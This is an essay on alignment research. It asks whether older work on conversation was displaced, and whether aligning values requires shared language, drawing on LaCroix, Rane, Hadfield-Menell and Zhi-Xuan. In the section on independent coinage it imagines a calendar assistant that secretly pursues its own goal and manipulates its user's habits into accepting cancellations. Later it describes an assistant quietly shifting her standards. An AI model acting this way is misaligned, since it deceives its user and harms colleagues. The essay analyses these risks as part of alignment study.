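To show that the concepts were relevant, a critic needs a failure that an idea such as Clark's grounding would help a designer foresee or repair, not just a resemblance. The calendar assistant that answers "Done" is a fair example, because it gives its user none of the evidence of understanding that Brennan described. But a designer might have reached the same remedy from Dewey's formula, which can also lead an assistant to ask a question and doesn't require a theory of conversation. The case for relevance is good for assistants that work with people, but much weaker for machines that might conceal their goals.

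Displacement is the hardest of the three to prove. A historian would need evidence, such as a letter or a rejected grant application, that researchers knew about the older ideas and set them aside. In his review, McCarthy advised historians of AI to look at old proposals, funders' internal memoranda and referees' reports, because researchers and funders often recorded hopes and reasons in them that never appeared in published papers.

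McCarthy's remark about Wiener shows that he knew about cybernetics and deliberately avoided it. He was avoiding analog feedback and a formidable colleague. Pask's theory of conversation did not yet exist, so it could not have been a reason. No comparable document has been found for 2014. Liberman found no citation of the sociologists in Yudkowsky's work, but that is just as likely if Yudkowsky had never heard of them.

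The evidence of displacement is better for recent years. Several researchers told Bo and colleagues in interviews that their advisers or institutions discouraged research with people. One doctoral student planned to "shoehorn in" the topics they thought important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A theorist avoided such studies for fear that colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research". These researchers knew of another way to work and met resistance to it. However, their experience concerns methods more than concepts, and people who volunteered were probably more interested in research with people than most of their colleagues were.

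McCarthy also gave a reason to be careful about assuming that neglected work was hidden. On a panel in about 1979, he asked who had read Turing's 1950 paper on thinking machines early in their work on AI, and the answers were negative. The paper became well known, he said, only after an anthology reprinted it in 1956. "Actual influences depend on what is actually read," he wrote. If AI's founders could overlook Turing's paper without anyone hiding it, their successors could easily overlook a psychologist's study of tangrams.

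### The case for independent coinage

The main alternative to the claim that older ideas were hidden is that AI researchers didn't need them to arrive at their term. They could take the word "align" from ordinary English and their model of the problem from principal-agent theory, as Bostrom did. Principal-agent theory fits the problem more closely than a theory of conversation does.

The founders also faced a different problem from Clark's or Lewis's. Two people with a pile of tangram cards have much in common before they speak. They get tired and bored, dislike looking foolish, and can usually tell when the other is confused. Philosophers sometimes call this shared background of needs, reactions and habits a *form of life*, a phrase from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A machine more capable than its makers might not share it. Jha and colleagues explain that people who fear a takeover think of such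 a machine as an adversary.

Better communication with an adversary can make things worse. Suppose the calendar assistant's goal were to keep its user from ever meeting a certain colleague. It could learn how the user phrases her requests, what she takes for granted, and which questions she answers with "okay" without reading them, then use this to get her to accept each cancellation. Clark's procedure helps partners discover that they have misunderstood each other, but not that one of them is acting in bad faith.

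If AI researchers coined the term independently, that would explain both the missing citations and the one-sided meaning, without assuming that undiscovered letters exist. A note from 2014 in which Russell or a member of MIRI discussed Pickering and Garrod would be strong evidence against this explanation.

Its argument about a different problem, however, covers only the machines the founders had in mind. In 2022 OpenAI applied the word "alignment" to InstructGPT, which was not more capable than its makers and answered ordinary requests in ordinary language. Much of what could go wrong between InstructGPT and its users was the kind of misunderstanding that Clark and Brennan had studied. The founders' reason for setting conversation aside did not apply to InstructGPT, but by then developers had adopted the word with its one-sided meaning.

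### Losing ideas without hiding them

Even if AI researchers coined their term independently, they may have missed something useful. A field can miss an idea because its researchers don't read the people who have it. Roytburg and Miller analysed over 6,000 papers and found that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly cite their own side, with only fragile connections between the two. Both groups are further still from the linguists and sociologists of the 1970s. Jha and colleagues rightly caution that citation counts can't show whether two groups' aims conflict. Citation counts also can't show whether one group's ideas would help the other.

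David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, wrote in 2023 about why safety researchers outside universities tend not to publish in the usual machine learning venues. According to Transformer, one reason they gave was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me," and another was that they did not know how to write such papers. People who give these reasons are unlikely to hear from someone who knows an older solution to their problem, even though they are not suppressing anything.

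Bo and colleagues give an example of the harm such neglect can do. Researchers in explainable AI built tools to explain a model's outputs, assuming that people would work better with a model they could understand. Psychologists already knew how to test this with users, but such experiments came only later, and they found that explanations could make people rely too much on a model and reach worse decisions.

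A similar experiment could show whether alignment researchers have lost anything by neglecting work on conversation. Developers could train two calendar assistants on ratings of their replies, but have one of them also state its interpretation of each request and wait for the user to accept it before acting. For each assistant, they could then count the cancelled meetings that users wished they had kept and the people who turned up for cancelled meetings.

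## Whether giving a machine values requires shared language and norms

An assistant that states its interpretation before acting has to use terms its user understands. Some writers go further and think that nobody can give a machine the right values without a shared language. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, claims that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment. By "linguistic communication" he means the human capacity to combine a limited vocabulary into an unlimited number of new messages. Alignment is "robust" if a machine's values are close enough to people's for the stakes involved, so a machine that runs a hospital would have to match people's values more closely than one that manages a calendar.

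### From unequal information to language

The main argument has four premises:

1. Principal-agent problems are primarily problems of unequal information.
2. Value alignment has the same structure as the principal-agent problem.
3. Solving a problem of unequal information requires a way to pass information on, and a more complex problem requires a richer way.
4. No other way of passing information on is as rich as language.

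If all four are true, complex cases of value alignment require language. LaCroix thinks the argument makes his claim plausible but does not call it definitive.

It is surprising to put information first, since people usually blame misalignment on differing objectives. LaCroix considers four cases:

| | Same objectives | Different objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal information | No problem | No problem |
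| Unequal information | Possible problem | Possible problem |

Parties with the same objectives can still fail to achieve them. Suppose a user thinks of a number from one to ten, and she and her assistant both win a prize if it guesses correctly. They will win only one time in ten unless she can tell it the number.

Only the case with different objectives and equal information is doubtful. LaCroix relies on the economic result that a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that makes the agent do what the principal would have done. But a contract works only on an agent that cares about what it offers and cannot escape its penalties. A fine would not deter an assistant that counts only empty hours. Its designers could make it care about fines, but that would change its objective. LaCroix also describes cases in which both parties know the facts but no court can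 verify them. He counts these as unequal information, although by his description the information is equal.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, give another reason to doubt that information matters more than values. In their model, a principal cannot write a contract and can only delegate a decision or make it herself. They prove that she should delegate every possible decision only if learning the agent's beliefs and values would make her own preferences agree almost perfectly with the agent's. This holds even if the agent is rational and she can see exactly how it thinks.

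Narrower delegation tolerates more misalignment. Suppose the calendar assistant always cancels everything. This is worth 6 to the user on a Friday without client meetings and −2 on a Friday with one, while clearing the day herself is always worth 4. If a fraction *q* of Fridays includes a client meeting, she should let the assistant handle them all when

$$6(1 - q) - 2q > 4$$

which means when *q* is below 1/4. Knowing the assistant's objective tells her when to use it but does not make the objective any better.

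The premise that complex problems require richer communication is easier to accept. How much two parties need to say also depends on what they already share, as Clark's tangram players showed. LaCroix cites research on children's sign languages as evidence that people with less common ground need a richer vocabulary and grammar. A machine may have little in common with its user, who might therefore have to tell it a great deal.

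Language can express many different instructions with few words. Nobody could learn a separate signal for each of the billions of ways to keep, move or cancel 20 meetings, but a user who can combine 3 verbs with 20 names needs only 23 words. However, three buttons beside each meeting would work too, without any words from the user. LaCroix might reply that the buttons form a small language, because the user combines them according to rules. He says similarly that if people think in a mental language, as some philosophers believe, then machines that might one day read their thoughts would be reading language too. Such replies defend the premise, but they also make it nearly true by definition, because any channel that can carry enough information will count as language.

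Language models have also changed the argument since LaCroix wrote his draft in July 2022. He denied that they were linguistic, arguing that they handle syntax without meaning and that users project understanding onto them. Whether or not he was right about meaning, models now follow complicated instructions in ordinary words, which is what he wanted language to make possible. LaCroix also worried that people might be unable to align a machine until they had already built one they could not control, because Bostrom had suggested that only a machine with general human-level intelligence could master language. He allowed that Bostrom might be mistaken, and fluent chatbots have since eased the worry by arriving before machines that can do everything people can.

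### Learning values by watching

A machine that could infer people's values from their behaviour might not need to be told them. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program observes someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. LaCroix objects that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, that people do not always act in their own best interest, and that there may be no time to observe them when the stakes are high.

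The first objection is stronger than it may seem. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss a common model of choice in which the probability of choosing option *c* is

$$P(c) \propto e^{\beta U(c)}$$

Here *U* is how much the user values the option and *β* is how reliably she chooses what she values. Reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. A user who loves free time and usually chooses well therefore behaves exactly like one who hates free time and usually chooses badly, and observing more choices won't distinguish them. Designers can reasonably assume that *β* is positive, but they can't learn this from the choices alone.

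Words are ambiguous too. Rane and colleagues cite the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" and point at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and each fits everything the linguist has seen.

Actions can work as well as words if both parties know the code. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell studied a robot that helps someone choose among slot machines when neither knows which pays best. The person could point to the first machine after every win and the second after every loss. A robot that knew this code would learn everything the person had seen, while one that took the pointing as advice might keep playing the wrong machine. He found that such codes can produce the best possible learning, but that the results can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes the actions differently from how the person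 encodes them. The pair needs a convention in Lewis's sense, but it need not be linguistic.

LaCroix also points to children, who acquire values without being programmed. They begin to make firm moral judgements at about three, while their language is developing. Apes, which have no language, show only the beginnings of morality. This evidence fits his claim but does not establish it, because children also change in many other ways in their first three years. He also cites studies in which infants helped other people from about 14 months, when most can say only a few words.

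### How a person sees the task

An observer can misread a person's preferences even when the person acts sensibly. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. The building is unlocked, but she thinks it is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude she prefers fast food.

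Rane and colleagues want the observer to estimate two things together: *R*, what Alice values, and *T̃*, how she thinks her surroundings work. If *ζ* is the route she takes, then

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\, P(R, \tilde{T})$$

Standard inverse reinforcement learning estimates only *R* and assumes that the person's picture of her surroundings is correct.

Suppose an observer sees Alice make three trips. On the first, she can reach the bakery from the street and goes there. On the other two, she would have to go through the building, and she ends up at the restaurant. Suppose also that when she thinks she can reach both places, she picks her favourite 95 per cent of the time. An observer who starts out undecided and assumes that she knows about the building will put the probability that she prefers fast food at

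$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.95^2}{0.05 \times 0.95^2 + 0.95 \times 0.05^2} = 0.95$$

An observer who gives even odds on whether she knows about it will be 91 per cent sure that she prefers the bakery. If she doesn't know, she had no real choice on the last two trips, so only the first trip shows her preference.

Rane and colleagues simulated people in three mazes made of blocks. Some blocks had notches that a person could walk through, but some of the simulated people treated every block as solid. In the hardest case, a person who preferred a pink goal could reach it without notches in only one maze, and went to a yellow goal in the other two. The standard method was confident that this person preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly chose pink. Rane and colleagues then showed the same routes to 100 people and asked them which goal each person preferred:

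| Person in the maze | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Knows about notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Knows about notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Doesn't know about notches, prefers pink | 70% |
| Doesn't know about notches, prefers yellow | 98% |

The participants' answers correlated more closely with the joint method (0.97) than with the standard one (0.76), but both figures are based on only four cases. The instructions also warned participants that people in the mazes might overlook the notches. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this hint, but not that they would think of it unprompted.

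The results are a problem for LaCroix's view, because 70 per cent of participants solved the hardest case without exchanging a word with the person in the maze. But a question such as "Did you know you could walk through there?" would probably have helped the other 30 per cent. The joint method's designers had also specified which misunderstanding it should look for, an advantage that a calendar assistant would lack. If a user keeps cancelling hospital appointments because she doesn't know that the clinic opens on Saturdays, the assistant may conclude that she doesn't care about her health. It could avoid this mistake only if it already considered that she might not know the opening hours, or if it asked her.

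In a 2024 paper, Rane and colleagues extend the argument from maps to concepts in general. Young children believe that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after seeing someone pour the same amount into both. A child and an adult who both want fair shares may therefore disagree about which shares are fair. Similarly, the assistant might value commitments as its user does and still not recognise lunch with a client as one. Rane and colleagues consider language vital but not sufficient for sharing concepts. They point out that RLHF works on a model's behaviour, and that nobody knows whether it gives the model concepts like those of the people who rate it.

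### Norms that fill the gaps

Even when a user and an assistant share the same concepts, they can't mention everything that matters. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and the law professor Gillian Hadfield start from the economics of contracts. No contract covers every eventuality, because the parties fail to think of some, find others too expensive to write down, and leave out terms a court could not check. Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons.

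Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. If a vase later appears in its path, it will knock the vase over, because its reward doesn't account for vases. A worker paid by the box will walk around it even if her contract doesn't cover vases either, because law and custom add unwritten terms to the contract. She knows that her employer could charge her for the damage or dismiss her, that other employers might hear of it, and that she would feel ashamed.

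Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need outside norms of this kind. They don't propose to build a list of norms into the machine, because the right answer depends too much on the situation. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, nobody may care about the vase, unless the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. The machine should instead predict how a community would judge an action in context, and treat expected condemnation as a cost. In simplified form, it could score each action *a* as

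$$R(a) - \lambda\, P(\text{people condemn } a)$$

where *R* is the reward its designers wrote and *λ* is the weight it gives to condemnation.

Suppose the calendar assistant earns 8 for cancelling everything and 5 for moving only internal meetings, and expects people to condemn these actions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. It will move only the internal meetings if

$$8 - 0.9\lambda < 5 - 0.1\lambda$$

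which means if *λ* is greater than 3.75.

### Understanding a norm and acting on it

A better grasp of language and office life could make the assistant's two probabilities more accurate, but it would not set *λ*. If *λ* were 0, the assistant could predict exactly how angry everyone would be and still cancel everything, just as confidence tricksters can understand their victims' norms very well and still cheat them.

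*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* treats predicting condemnation and giving it weight as separate tasks. People do the second partly through shame and guilt, which make them care about a judgement even when nobody will punish them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think designers could imitate this by making a machine count a predicted judgement as a loss. This is still value-loading, but on a smaller scale, because designers have to make the machine give weight to people's judgements but no longer have to list everything people care about. A very capable machine might be able to change that weight.

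LaCroix concedes that information alone cannot cause action and that people who share a language often fail to align their values. He claims only that language is necessary for aligning values, so the gap between understanding and caring does not refute him. But it means a machine could fully meet his condition and still be dangerous.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are a poor target for alignment because they change, depend on other people's preferences and norms, and sometimes fail to rank the options. They instead want AI systems to meet standards that suit their social roles, and they want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate those standards.

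For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant does not assume it knows what its user wants. When her options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice without choosing for her. It could help a user whose preferences among three Friday appointments are circular, as in McCulloch's theory, without having to score the appointments. It also respects other people's interests, so it might refuse to send a user's rival the wrong interview time.

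According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, developers already do something similar under another name. The people who rate outputs for RLHF usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than say what they would want for themselves. This describes the practice well, but the proposal as a whole is an untested research agenda. It also leaves much of the meaning of "good" unspecified. A good assistant keeps callers away from the boss in one office and makes sure that everyone knows her plans in another. People would have to settle such differences among themselves. The proposal therefore depends on coordination among people, and the machine still has to meet a standard that others have set.

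### When both sides adjust

In research on two-way alignment, such as *Alignment Games*, the machine helps set the standard. The user and her assistant could negotiate how much notice of a cancellation is appropriate. Blevins's 2026 measurements of conversations with ChatGPT show that both sides adjust their words, although people can borrow a noun without changing their standards.

If standards move in the same way, a machine could change them without meaning to. Suppose the user thinks that colleagues deserve four days' notice, and the assistant's training favours none. In each exchange, she moves a tenth of the way towards its standard and it moves three-tenths of the way towards hers. If *h* is her standard and *m* is the assistant's, then

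$$h_{t+1} = h_t + 0.1\,(m_t - h_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = m_t + 0.3\,(h_t - m_t)$$

They end up agreeing on three days, with the assistant doing most of the adjusting. But suppose it has no memory and starts each conversation from its original standard. Each conversation then reduces the notice she thinks people deserve by a quarter, and after five she accepts about one day. These rates are invented, and people may hold on to their standards much more firmly. Still, she and the assistant agree at the end of every conversation, so neither would notice a misunderstanding, and the colleagues who get less notice take no part in the conversations.

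Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise a similar danger, that a system serving a person's current preferences may shift or manipulate them. Preventing this would require distinguishing legitimate changes of value from illegitimate ones, and they admit that it is not obvious how to do so. A ban on all influence would be too strict, because people often want to change their values, for example when they practise an art to appreciate it better.

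### When the norms are unjust

An assistant that learned an office's norms perfectly might learn bad ones. Suppose everyone expects women to move their meetings whenever a man asks. Nobody would condemn the assistant for automatically moving the women's meetings, so a penalty for expected condemnation would not stop it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* proposes machines that can predict how people would respond to an action under a set of norms, "whatever its content". This means designers don't have to decide which norms are right, but it gives them no protection against wrong ones.

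Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find the same problem in ratings. If most raters fail to notice certain antisemitic tropes, a model trained on the majority's judgement will almost certainly do harm. They suggest choosing raters from the people most directly affected, or sometimes giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. Either rule could protect a minority that the majority ignores, but whoever picks the rule has to make a moral judgement that existing norms cannot settle. Stokes and Hewitt would not have to take a position on sexism to describe how people in a sexist office excuse their behaviour, but someone who builds an assistant for that office would.

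### What remains of the claim

LaCroix's claim is too strong if "language" means ordinary human language. Buttons and agreed signals can convey a lot of information, and an observer can learn a lot from behaviour. Simple machines may need even less. Shapiro's simulated car learned several styles of driving from a few rewards, without conversation, and LaCroix himself accepts that food or an electric shock may be enough to align simple objectives.

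A narrower claim still holds, which is that a machine acting on open-ended requests has to interpret people's words and actions as they mean them and know what they leave unsaid because everyone around them takes it for granted. Its designers can supply much of this in advance by training it on what people have written. But the assistant could not learn from any training text that a particular colleague will be on a train this Friday, or whether the user would mind disappointing him. It has to learn such things from the people involved, which requires some shared way of communicating with them.

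This applies to a machine that already gives weight to what it learns. Designers who worry that a machine may be hiding its goals gain much less from a shared language.
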